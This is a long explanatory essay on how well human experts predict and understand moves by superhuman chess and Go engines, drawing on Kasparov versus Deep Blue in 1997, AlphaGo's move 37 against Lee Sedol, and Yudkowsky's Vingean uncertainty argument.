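# How well experts anticipate and understand the moves of superhuman Go and chess engines

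## What does it mean to anticipate a player stronger than yourself?

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no hidden information and no element of chance. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. Such programs are called engines. An engine is superhuman if it is stronger than the best people in even games, though it can still make mistakes. Experts have continued to play against engines, watch them and train with them since those matches, so there is now a long record of how well people foresee and understand play that is better than their own.

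### The games, the players and the ratings

In chess, each side has sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares and tries to checkmate the enemy king, which means attacking it so that no reply can save it. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. A group of stones is removed when it has no empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Nobody can work through every possible sequence of moves in either game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, estimates about 35 legal moves per position and 80 turns per game for chess, and about 250 moves and 150 turns for Go. By these figures, the number of possible sequences has more than 120 digits in chess and about 360 in Go.

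Grandmaster is the highest title that the international chess federation awards. Go professionals qualify through national associations, mostly in China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and have usually studied full time since childhood.

Elo ratings measure players' strength from their game results. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. A 230-point lead gives an expected score of 79 percent, and a 400-point lead gives 91 percent. Ratings are comparable only among players who play each other, and people now seldom play serious matches against engines, so comparisons between the human and engine lists are rough. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the engine Stockfish 18 between 3553 and 3665, depending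 on the time allowed. Taken at face value, these ratings predict that Carlsen at his peak would score one or two points in a hundred games against Stockfish.

### How the engines choose a move

Deep Blue used tree search. It tried a move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, and so on until it had to stop. It scored the position at the end of each branch by rules its makers had written. Losing a queen lowered the score a lot, and having bishops stuck behind their own pawns lowered it a little. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in an average three-minute think by the Washington Examiner's calculation.

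Go programs before AlphaGo also searched, but had reached only strong amateur level. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, gave AlphaGo two neural networks to reduce the amount of searching. The policy network assigns each legal move in a position a probability without looking ahead, so the search can concentrate on a few candidates. Silver and colleagues first trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server, after which it picked the human expert's move 57 percent of the time. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the search doesn't have to run to the end of the game. The team had a policy network play millions of games against itself, then trained the value network to predict the winner of a game from a single position.

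The search combines the policy and value networks by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, always choosing the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves the policy network gave a higher probability, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. When the simulation reaches a new position, the value network scores it. (AlphaGo also quickly played the game out from there and mixed in the result.) The score then updates the average of every move along the path. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. A move that starts with a low probability can therefore still be chosen if it gets a few visits and those visits produce high scores.

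AlphaZero, which DeepMind revealed in 2017, no longer learned from human games. It started with the rules and learned only by playing itself, and it used the same method for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu first released in 2019, is a free Go engine that follows the same general plan. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess engine that volunteers built on AlphaZero's published method. Stockfish, also free, is a chess engine of the older kind, closer to Deep Blue, although its developers added a small, fast neural network to score positions in August 2020. The two kinds of engine have since partly merged. A Leela network scored all the training positions for Stockfish 19, the newest version.

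### Four things an expert might be able to do

Suppose a grandmaster follows one of Stockfish's games with the next move hidden. The grandmaster *predicts the move* if they name it before seeing it. Some moves take little skill to predict. If Stockfish's opponent has just captured a queen and only one piece can recapture, a club player will get it right.

*Predicting the result* means saying who will win, which a person can do without foreseeing any of the moves. It depends on knowing how strong the players are, and experts have badly misjudged this. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, from January 2016, the European champion Fan Hui recalled expecting to beat AlphaGo, as did the match referee. Fan lost all five games. Asked about AlphaGo's coming match with Lee Sedol, Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist whose program solved draughts, said he would bet on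 the human, and Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation called the match even. AlphaGo won four of the five games.

Judging a move once it is shown is easier than finding it. In an informal game against Fan Hui, AlphaGo's search predicted one reply, but he played another. Silver and colleagues report that in his commentary after the game, he preferred the move AlphaGo had predicted.

*Explaining the move* can require more or less of an expert. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a fairly low standard, under which an expert understands a move if they can give the pros and cons that make it a leading candidate, even if they cannot say why it beats the next-best one. The post claims that experts can understand most of AlphaZero's chess moves in this sense, and many of the puzzling ones after playing out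 a few variations, but it gives no count. A stricter standard would require the expert to explain why the engine's move is better than the one they wanted to play. An expert can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

### The argument from copying

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, gave the best-known argument that the first of these abilities must have a limit. He made it in two 2008 blog essays, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*, with Kasparov as the stronger player. Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, has the version with Deep Blue in its entry *Vingean uncertainty*. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wanted to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character and was told in a rejection letter that neither he nor anyone else could.

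A spectator who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Anyone who cannot play that well therefore cannot predict all of its moves. Deep Blue's engineers built a machine that played better than they did, so they too could not foresee all of its moves by their own judgement.

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew that it searched for winning positions and could expect it to reach them. *Belief in Intelligence* compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot guess the next turn but is confident of arriving. In the same essay, Yudkowsky admits that he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", because he can only look for the best move with his own modest skill. His belief that Kasparov is better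 affects only whom he expects to win.

Arbital describes an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. At each turn, a spectator writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both machines, yet a decent player would expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. If RandomBlue plays a move the spectator thought unlikely, it is probably a blunder chosen by chance, whereas an unlikely move from Deep Blue is probably better than the spectator realized, because Deep Blue's search ranked it above the obvious candidates. On this view, the commentators who saw AlphaGo play move 37 against Lee Sedol, a move they had thought almost impossible, should have lowered their estimate of Lee's chances.

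One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that there is nothing strange about predicting a result without predicting the moves that lead to it. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, anyone can predict the room's temperature without predicting when the heating will switch on. The reader wrote that we expect Kasparov to win because his record shows that he can. That seems right to me as far as it goes, and it also explains the bad forecasts of January 2016.

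 AlphaGo had almost no public record for anyone to go on.

### How much does the argument rule out?

The argument rules out only perfect prediction by unaided people. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes the proviso "without machine aid". The proviso matters because, as a reader's comment there points out, anyone with the program's code, a pencil and enough paper could work out Deep Blue's move exactly. At one position a second, three minutes of Deep Blue's search would take a person more than 1,100 years. In practice, the way to predict an engine is to run another copy of it, which doesn't measure the person's own skill. The argument also doesn't apply to games so simple that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses.

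Partial prediction has been tested almost directly. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on Stockfish's evaluations and choices and then had them play chess, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's copying spectator does. They compared five players trained on a small set of games and five trained on a larger one. Within each group, the players that picked Stockfish's move more often were also stronger, with no exceptions. The weakest players agreed with Stockfish in about 22 percent of positions and had ratings near 1050, while the best agreed in 48.7 percent and reached 1995. Stockfish was rated 2689, so by the Elo formula the best player would be expected to score about two points in a hundred games against it.

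Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had already taken the approach much further, using 15 billion of Stockfish's move evaluations. Their largest network played online blitz chess against people at grandmaster level without any search. According to *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), the most accurate model from Ruoss and colleagues picked Stockfish's top move 63.5 percent of the time. In a tournament among programs, the network still finished about 400 points below the version of Stockfish it had learned from. A player can therefore predict well over half of an engine's moves and still lose to it nearly every time, so a grandmaster who predicted as many would not contradict Yudkowsky.

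The same gap exists within the engines. AlphaZero's policy network learns to predict which moves its own search will favour. When Ruoss and colleagues had that network play without search, its rating was 1777, compared with 2470 for AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. The two ratings would be equal if the network predicted the search perfectly.

A spectator can score well at guessing an engine's moves and still lose badly to it, partly because many moves are easy. Yosha Chess' *Oracle*, an informal source, reports that amateurs rated 1100 to 1900 play Stockfish's first choice on 39 percent of moves, though any grandmaster would beat them. Some wrong guesses are also harmless. Ruoss and colleagues found positions where Stockfish gave several moves the same value, and they picked one of them as the "best"; a spectator who named another would have been marked wrong for a move that Stockfish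 valued equally. But even infrequent errors can lose a game. A spectator who is right nine times in ten still departs from the engine about four times in a forty-move game, and one of those errors may lose a piece.

Experts surprised by an engine's move can usually assume that the move is good, but not always, because the engine is sometimes wrong. The blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a fortress, a position in which one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. A human sees at once that it is a draw. Stockfish scores it as winning until its search reaches the point where fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move end the game. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero does no better on such positions, though *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of a newer Leela network that rates a different fortress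 correctly and finds the only move that holds it. Positions like these are rare.

Failing to guess a player's move doesn't prove that you are weaker, since two grandmasters of equal strength often prefer different moves. A perfect guesser would also have to reproduce the engine's mistakes along with its good moves. Logic alone can't settle how well experts do, so we have to watch them at the board to learn how many of an engine's moves they can predict, whether they miss quiet moves or tactical ones, and whether they see the point of a move afterwards.

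## How did Kasparov misread Deep Blue in 1997?

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. In May 1997 he played a rebuilt machine over six games in New York and lost 3½–2½. Most experts had expected him to score at least four points again, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997).

Kasparov had no games by the new machine to study, so he prepared for computers in general. In an essay for Time after the match, which Schaeffer and Plaat quote, he described his plan as the conventional wisdom of avoiding early fights, manoeuvring slowly and waiting for the machine to make positional mistakes. These are misjudgements of lasting features of a position, such as weak pawns or a badly placed bishop. Computers were already dangerous at tactics, which are short forcing sequences. Kasparov also assumed that a computer would take pawns and pieces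 when it could, so a player could bait it with a pawn.

All this was reasonable for the chess programs people could buy in 1997. But in *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (Spicer, 2006), Campbell, one of the three IBM scientists who designed Deep Blue, said such programs had become trivial opponents for it. IBM had instead brought in grandmasters to look for its weaknesses. In 1997 the machine's chips recognised perhaps 8,000 board patterns, up from a few thousand in 1996.

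Chess players write a move as a letter for the piece followed by the square it lands on. The letters are K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop and N for knight, and pawns have no letter. Columns are lettered a to h from White's left, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. An x marks a capture and a + marks a check. Three dots after the move number show that Black made the move, so 44...Rd1 means Black's 44th move was rook to d1.

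### The rook move in game 1

Kasparov played White in game 1. By move 44 he had a rook and a bishop against two rooks, and two pawns side by side on f6 and g6, each two moves from becoming a queen. The obvious try for Black was 44...Rf5+, which checks the king on f2 and attacks the f6 pawn. Deep Blue instead played 44...Rd1, moving the rook to the far end of the board, where it attacked nothing and did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov pushed a pawn to g7, and Deep Blue resigned.

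Black was losing anyway, but the check would have made White work for the win. Grandmaster John Nunn's notes, in ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, follow the check for up to sixteen more moves. It was puzzling that a machine that searched so fast would instead play a move that lost at once. One possible explanation is that it had searched far enough past the check to find that the check was hopeless too.

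Campbell told the radio producer Stephanie Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that he had heard Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic of the move. Klint Finley (2012) reports that Campbell also told the statistician Nate Silver, for Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, that Kasparov had decided the move "must be a sign of superior intelligence" and had never considered a bug.

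Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty and knew chess programs far better than Kasparov did, made a similar inference. When the bug story came out, he dismissed it in an online discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*. Another member recalls there that Hyatt's analysis suggested 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue saw, which would have taken an extremely deep search. Hyatt accepted that there had been a bug after other members quoted the book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips.

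### Where the rook move came from

Hsu gave the older account in his 2002 book Behind Deep Blue. In the passages quoted in Hyatt's discussion, Hsu writes that Deep Blue was going to play 44...Rf5, which would have prolonged the game, but a bug made it play 44...Rd1. The bug involved how the program handled its clock, and it had already made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training game against a player named Christiansen. Joe Hoane, the third of the designers, fixed it the night after game 1.

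In Hsu's version, the program had found its move and a bug replaced it. Campbell gave a similar account in an interview with Foo, saying that the program was calculating a move that would make the game last as long as possible and at the last second switched to a completely different one. But Finley, summarizing what Campbell told Nate Silver, wrote that the machine could not select a move and picked one at random. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, also describes a fail-safe for when the program could find no desirable move. Since Campbell's words to Foo fit Hsu's version, other people may have introduced the fallback when they retold the story.

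Both Hsu and Campbell use the word "random", but this needn't mean that anyone programmed Deep Blue to choose moves by chance. A member of Hyatt's discussion notes that a bug can also produce an effectively random choice. Either way, the move did not come from the search's ranking, so there was no logic for Kasparov's team to find.

IBM later published Deep Blue's logs, which record its search at each move. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who tested the machine full-time, wrote in a comment under Albert Silver's *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015) that every move appears in the logs as the program's preferred line just before it was played. If Hsu is right, 44...Rd1 is an exception, because the program should have preferred 44...Rf5. Benjamin was answering accusations about game 2 and may have overlooked this exception. The log entry for move 44 should settle the question, but Campbell doesn't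 cite it in these interviews, nor does Hsu in the quoted passages.

The evidence for a bug is still good. Two of Deep Blue's builders describe the bug, and one of them, Hsu, did so ten years before Nate Silver's book made it famous. It had also already spoiled a training game.

### The pawns Deep Blue left alone in game 2

Kasparov played Black in game 2 and kept the position closed, with pawns blocking most of the lines. At move 36 the material was level, but his pawns on a6 and b5 were weak, and Deep Blue could have attacked them with 36.Qb6. According to Nunn's notes, which Albert Silver reprints, White would then win two pawns, but Black would push his e5 pawn to e4. This would open a line for his bishop, clear e5 for his queen and give him threats.

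Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns with 36.axb5 axb5 and then played 37.Be4. The bishop blocked Black's e-pawn and so prevented his threats. Nunn noted that most programs of the time, including the commercial engines Fritz and Hiarcs, took the pawns Black offered. Mig Greengard, Kasparov's aide and spokesman, told Foo that Kasparov had set a kind of trap that computers always fell for, and that he was badly disoriented when Deep Blue avoided it.

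In the Time essay, Kasparov wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger." According to the log, Deep Blue avoided the trap by calculating, which he already knew computers were good at. Hyatt posted the entry for move 37, when Deep Blue could again have played Qb6. The search looked one level deeper at each pass. At the tenth level, Qb6 still scored highest, with an advantage of 0.55 pawns. At the eleventh, its score fell to 0.32, and Be4 came out slightly ahead at 0.37. If the search had stopped one level earlier, Deep Blue would have played the kind of move Kasparov expected.

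(The sources disagree about how long this took. Schaeffer and Plaat give roughly 15 minutes, against a normal allotment of three, while the last time in Hyatt's log entry is 199 seconds.)

Engines took years to agree on 36.axb5. Lar Mader left Fritz 9 running on the position for a day and Deep Shredder 9 for two, and neither chose the move (*Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, 2006). By 2015 the leading engines Komodo 8, Stockfish 6 and Houdini 4 all did, according to Albert Silver. But Komodo also rated 36.Qb6 as perfectly good if White followed it with 37.Be4 instead of taking pawns. So 36.axb5 was an excellent move, but White had more than one way to keep a large advantage.

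### Suspicion and resignation

Kasparov resigned after 45.Ra6. Within a day, chess players on the internet had found that he could have drawn with 45...Qe3, which gives up a bishop but brings the queen close to White's exposed king. After 46.Qxd6 Re8, Black threatens perpetual check, an endless series of checks that makes the game a draw. Deep Blue had made this possible with 44.Kf1, which put its king on the wrong square. Kasparov's team waited until lunch the next day to tell him. Schaeffer and Plaat report that he thought for five minutes and then conceded that he had missed a draw. He later said that he had never before resigned a drawn position.

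The draw was hard to see. A participant in the forum thread *Deep Blue* recalls that several people spent all night with every computer they had before they could convince everyone it was a draw. According to The Independent's report at the time, C. J. Tan of the IBM team announced during game 3 that Deep Blue had analysed 45...Qe3 for several minutes and judged it a draw. Ten years later, the engine Rybka seemed to find a win for White with 47.Qd7+ Re7 48.Qc6. The forum user MikeGL, in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, then found with Stockfish 8 that Black can still hold. These informal analyses suggest that the position was a draw with exact play, though White could still have set Black problems.

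Kasparov could not understand how the machine that found 37.Be4 in game 2 had also missed an "easy" draw. After game 3, he told the audience that only the world's top players could have found 37.Be4, and he suggested that people might have been choosing Deep Blue's moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation would be obvious to a chess programmer. Everything that mattered about 37.Be4 lay within Deep Blue's search depth, but the perpetual check that would have drawn the game lay slightly beyond it. They also point out that Kasparov had missed the draw himself.

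No evidence of human help has emerged, and the log for 37.Be4 fits an ordinary search. But IBM made the suspicion harder to dispel by withholding the printouts during the match. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that IBM also released the detailed logs only after decommissioning the machine, so nobody could rerun the position on Deep Blue. Benjamin says Kasparov saw the logs right after the match, but Kasparov wrote in Time that he had still not received the complete set.

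### Did the bug cost Kasparov game 2?

Campbell and Greengard, from opposite camps, agree that Kasparov resigned because he assumed Deep Blue would not have allowed a draw. Greengard told Foo that against a person Kasparov might have tried 45...Qe3 in the hope of a miscalculation, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt."

Campbell and Greengard disagree about where this trust came from. Campbell suggested that it started with the rook move in game 1, but said he didn't know whether this was true. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. Greengard himself thinks the shock came in game 2, when Deep Blue refused the bait.

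Kasparov had a reason to deny being fooled by a bug, so his denial alone is weak evidence, but the record from 1997 supports him. Schaeffer and Plaat, who covered the match closely, describe him as exuberant after game 1 and write that the machine's play had exactly matched his expectations. Their report never mentions 44...Rd1. In the passages they quote from his Time essay, Kasparov traces the damage to game 2, which he said "left a scar in my memory." The only contrary evidence is Campbell's secondhand account of the team's late night, and Kasparov's team could have puzzled over the move without him losing confidence. The link between the bug and his resignation is a guess, though it may be partly right, since he would have been readier to see great depth in 37.Be4 if he already suspected the machine could calculate that deeply.

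Popular accounts have made the link look firmer by merging games 1 and 2. Finley quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan on an "incredibly refined move" that upset Kasparov, then says the bug produced it, and TIME suggests the same. But Seirawan was describing a move from game 2, which Deep Blue's search chose. The bug produced the rook move in game 1.

### Games 3 to 5

Kasparov wrote that game 2 kept him from his usual concentration for the rest of the match, but this is hard to see in his moves, at least in game 3. In *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver (2014) used the engine of that name to check games 3 and 4 and found no real mistakes by Kasparov in game 3. Kasparov opened that game with the unusual 1.d3 to take Deep Blue out of its stored openings, and the game was a draw.

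In game 4, experts made the opposite mistake and underrated Deep Blue's moves. Nunn wrote that 22.a3 had no visible purpose, that 23.Nc3 undid the machine's earlier good work, and that 24.b4, which pushed a pawn away from its own king, was very ugly. Komodo chose all three moves and rated the position as roughly level throughout. Its analysis agreed with Nunn's criticism only at 26.b5. The earlier moves were not the blunders they appeared to be, though Nunn may still have been right that the position was awkward to play. Nunn also believed that Kasparov had missed a win with 51...d4, but Komodo refuted this with 52.Rh6, and Deep Blue's log shows that it had the same reply ready. The game was drawn, which left the match level, but Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov looked beaten afterwards.

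In game 5 Kasparov again took a quiet move, the edge-pawn advance 11...h5, as a sign of human help. *Komodo 8*, the next part of Albert Silver's series (2015), reprints the log, which shows that the search ranked castling first until the tenth level and then rated 11...h5 higher by a tenth of a pawn. Kasparov later reached a winning position but missed 44.Rg7+, and Deep Blue escaped with another draw. Deep Blue's own search had not found 44.Rg7+ either, and Nunn sensed that the moment was critical without finding the exact move, so Kasparov's miss should not be blamed on nerves.

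### The knight sacrifice in game 6

With the score at 2½–2½, Kasparov had Black and played 7...h6, attacking a knight. Deep Blue answered 8.Nxe6, giving up the knight for a pawn, and Black's king never reached safety. Kasparov resigned after White's 19th move, less than an hour into the game.

At the time, many people thought Kasparov had mixed up his moves. The normal order is 7...Bd6 and then ...h6, and The Independent wrote that he "simply forgot" to play the bishop move first. Schaeffer and Plaat thought so too, partly because of the horror on his face. Kasparov has since given a different explanation, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. He said he knew that 7...h6 invited a very strong sacrifice, but he believed that machines do not give up a piece for a pawn unless they can see a concrete gain, so he expected the knight to retreat to e4. When Deep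 Blue made the sacrifice immediately, he concluded that the move was in its opening book, the set of moves its team had stored before the game.

Kasparov gave his explanation long after the event, and it makes him look less careless. But Hsu, who had no reason to protect him, also wrote that Kasparov had prepared 7...h6, according to Cape Argus (2024). Kasparov would presumably have looked just as horrified whether he had forgotten a move or lost a gamble.

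If Kasparov is telling the truth and the capture came from the opening book, he may have been right about what Deep Blue's search would choose and still lost, because the search did not choose the move. He had suspected for days that people were feeding the machine moves, but he did not allow for the opening book, the one way they could legally do so.

### Depth or error?

Kasparov at first underestimated Deep Blue. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he refused to believe it could be much better than commercial programs. When it played a move he thought no computer would play, he jumped to the conclusion that it understood danger and would not allow a draw, or that a grandmaster was secretly helping it. Both beliefs led him to overestimate its next moves. He could have concluded instead that it searched a little deeper than he had thought.

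Depth is usually the better explanation for a strange move, though. Campbell told Spicer that the builders often assumed a move was a bug, investigated it at length and found that every alternative was worse. He explained that people dismiss most possible moves without looking at them and occasionally dismiss a good one, which the program did not do. By the end, a strange move was "almost always a good move rather than a bug". The RandomBlue argument leads to the same conclusion, but it holds only if the move came from the search, and 44...Rd1 did not.

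A sensible rule can mislead in a particular case. Suppose, for illustration, that 19 in 20 strange moves come from deep search and one comes from a bug. Suppose also that deep search would choose an immediate loss over a longer defence in only one strange move in 200, while a bug would do so half the time. When a strange move does lose immediately, the odds in favour of deep search fall by a factor of 100, from 19:1 to 0.19:1, and a bug becomes about five times as likely. Kasparov could have made this comparison without knowing anything about Deep Blue's code, because 44...Rd1 lost at once and a machine that saw further than he did should have been able to hold out longer.

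Deep Blue's thinking time in game 2 could have helped Kasparov a little. Campbell explained that Deep Blue took extra time when its search was going wrong. If it did spend 15 minutes on 37.Be4, that was a sign that its first choice had run into trouble. But a player would also expect a long pause if a grandmaster were stepping in, and Kasparov could not have told the two apart without the log, which he did not have.

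At the end of game 2, Kasparov could have played 45...Qe3 and waited for the reply. He could have done this without knowing how Deep Blue worked or calculating the whole drawing line, which had kept analysts and their computers busy all night. At worst he would have lost a game he was about to resign anyway, and if Deep Blue had no win, he would have drawn.

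## Why did nobody expect AlphaGo's move 37?

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in five games in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Google's log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), lists the terms as no handicap, a million dollars for the winner, and two hours per player in each game, followed by three 60-second countdown periods. Lee had won 18 world titles, and most people who knew Go expected him to win, but he lost 4–1. In the second game, the professional commentating at first took AlphaGo's move 37 (counting both players' moves) for a clerical error.

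### The forecasts

Lee's own forecast was among the boldest. In late February he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to the Associated Press report *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016). He had studied AlphaGo's October games against Fan Hui, judged the program slightly weaker than himself, and thought it had not had time to improve much. He was less sure that he could beat it in a year's time.

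By the day before the match, Lee was slightly less confident. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* (2016) reports that, after hearing an explanation of the algorithm, he thought it might have acquired some human intuition. He no longer expected to win every game. Yoon's *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m.* (2016) quotes him telling reporters that he might lose a game "if I make a human mistake".

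Jonathan Schaeffer also backed Lee, citing the history of computer chess. He told Nature, in comments republished by Scientific American, that Deep Blue and its predecessors began beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took eight more years to beat the champion. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy, very good but short of experience, and allowed that it might catch up with the top players within a year or two.

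The October games gave Lee and Schaeffer some support. Go experts had found errors in AlphaGo's play, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Fan lost all five formal games but won two of the five faster, informal games that Silver and colleagues also list. He ranked 633rd in the world at the time, so a program that lost two of ten games to him did not look ready for Lee.

But DeepMind kept training AlphaGo for another five months, with Fan as an adviser, and nobody outside the company had seen the new version play. Lee's reasoning would have been sound for a human opponent, since a top professional hardly changes in five months. DeepMind had better information but was still unsure AlphaGo would win. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said in January that the team would be very disappointed to lose, but that he had put no money on winning. After the match, Google wrote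 that the result had surprised everyone, including Google itself.

Lee quickly revised his opinion of AlphaGo. He later said that he had underestimated it in game 1, and after game 2 he hoped to win at least one game.

### A stone on the fifth line

Go players count lines inward from the edge of the board. Territory takes the fewest stones to enclose near the edge, because the edge serves as one of the walls. A row of stones on the third line encloses two points for every stone, and a row on the fourth line encloses three. Stones further in enclose little by themselves, but they help in later fights across the centre, an effect players call influence.

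A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side towards the centre, to press it down towards the edge. Usually the defender crawls along the side and takes territory while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. A shoulder hit against a third-line stone is played on the fourth line, and the defender gets about two points for each stone of the crawl. Against a fourth-line stone, the defender gets three, which teachers considered too much to give away. Silver said in a 2020 interview that Go players learn from a very young age to play the shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), a collection of stories about AI systems that surprised their makers.

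AlphaGo played Black in game 2. With move 36, Lee placed a stone on the fourth line, halfway up the right side, to claim the area behind it. AlphaGo answered with move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line.

Ken Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, watched the game live and wrote about the move in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016). Lee, playing White, had a stone at Q11 (column Q, row 11), and AlphaGo, playing Black, placed its stone at P10. Regan at first took this for a beginner's move, because White could reply at Q10 and firm up the whole right side. Michael Redmond, who was commentating in English and holds the highest professional rank, 9 dan, thought P7 would be more normal, since it would support Black's stones in the lower right and prepare to dispute White's claim.

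The trade that teachers warned against did not happen in its textbook form. Instead of taking the territory, Lee played P11, on the other side of AlphaGo's stone, because he felt he had to defend the upper part of the board. Late in the game, AlphaGo pushed Lee's boundary on the right back by two lines.

AlphaGo had also played odd moves before move 37. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), written the same day, traces how move 37 fitted with them. At move 13 AlphaGo left the bottom of the board, where professionals always extended first. Move 15 was a peep, which threatens to cut between two enemy stones, and professionals usually kept that threat for much later. AlphaGo added another stone there at move 29, and move 37, a shoulder hit, made the group work together. AlphaGo ended up with about ten points of territory there. Spectators who had dismissed move 15 as premature were less likely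 to see the purpose of move 37.

### Fifteen minutes

Redmond put move 37 on his demonstration board, then took it off because he thought someone had relayed the wrong point. An error was plausible, since Aja Huang of DeepMind placed AlphaGo's stones on the real board by hand, and misplacing one by a single line would have produced a move that looked this strange. Redmond called the move very surprising, and his co-commentator Chris Garlock, a strong amateur, said he had thought it was a mistake. Neither could tell the audience whether it was good.

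Accounts differ on where Lee was when AlphaGo played move 37. In one, he saw the move and left the room, and a commentator guessed that he had gone to wash his face. Gigaom reports that he was already outside smoking, in which case his absence had nothing to do with the move.

Lee's clock is better evidence of shock. Regan reports that Lee used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before replying. Other accounts give nearly 15, perhaps because they count only from his return to the table. Regan's figure is preferable because he followed the game live and gives the time Lee had left. *Thinking time charts for AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol* (yoyoma, 2016) also shows a spike in Lee's thinking time at this reply. But it shows a similar spike in game 1, where Lee was answering an ordinary invasion, so a long think doesn't by itself prove shock.

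Fan Hui, who was in the building, also found the move odd at first, but by his own account he saw after about ten seconds how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. "It's not a human move," he said, and he kept calling it beautiful. No other expert is on record as seeing the point of the move so quickly. But Fan had spent five months playing AlphaGo, and he gave this account after the game, when he knew that AlphaGo had won.

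The reaction was slower in DeepMind's London office, as Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, described it for Dharna and colleagues ten years later. His colleague Lucas Baker, a good Go player who also knew the technology behind AlphaGo, was narrating the games for the staff. At move 37 Baker was taken aback and paused, then tried to work out aloud why AlphaGo had chosen it. He said he would not expect to see such a move in a human game. The staff, including people who had helped build AlphaGo, spent the next hour or two discussing what the program's plan might be, but they could only guess.

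The experts also couldn't tell who was ahead. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said that the professional commentators kept changing their minds, which made his team nervous, while AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances rose steadily through the second half. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) quotes him and reports that Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned, a wide margin between strong players. Lee had a clearer view of the game than the commentators did, and said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading.

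### What "one in ten thousand" means

In its statement after the match, Google wrote that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, shortens this to a chance "of being used". Without "by a human", readers can easily mistake the figure for AlphaGo's chance of winning with the move, or for the chance that AlphaGo would choose it.

The figure comes from the policy network, which had learned to imitate players on an internet server. Silver and colleagues give their rank there as 6 to 9 dan. By that figure, about one in 10,000 such players would have played move 37 in AlphaGo's place.

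With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were still empty. Someone picking one of them at random would have chosen AlphaGo's move about once in 325 tries, some 30 times the network's estimate for a strong player. Strong players had learned to avoid the move rather than simply overlooked it.

The exact figure is less reliable than the general point. Nobody can check it by counting how often people played the move, because the position had never come up before. The network was good at guessing likely moves, but that is little evidence of its accuracy for very rare ones. It also imitated strong players on a public server who were weaker than Lee, and more than a third of their games began with handicap stones. A top professional with an hour and a half left on the clock might have played the move somewhat more often, or never.

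### How the search chose it anyway

If the network gave the move one chance in ten thousand, the search must have overruled it. Each simulation goes to the move with the highest total of average result and bonus. In the version Silver and colleagues give, the total for a move a is

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. An even game is 0, and a 60 percent chance of winning is 0.2. P(a), also called the prior, is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move. N is the total number of simulations from the position, and n(a) is the number that tried this move. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and DeepMind used 5 against Fan Hui.

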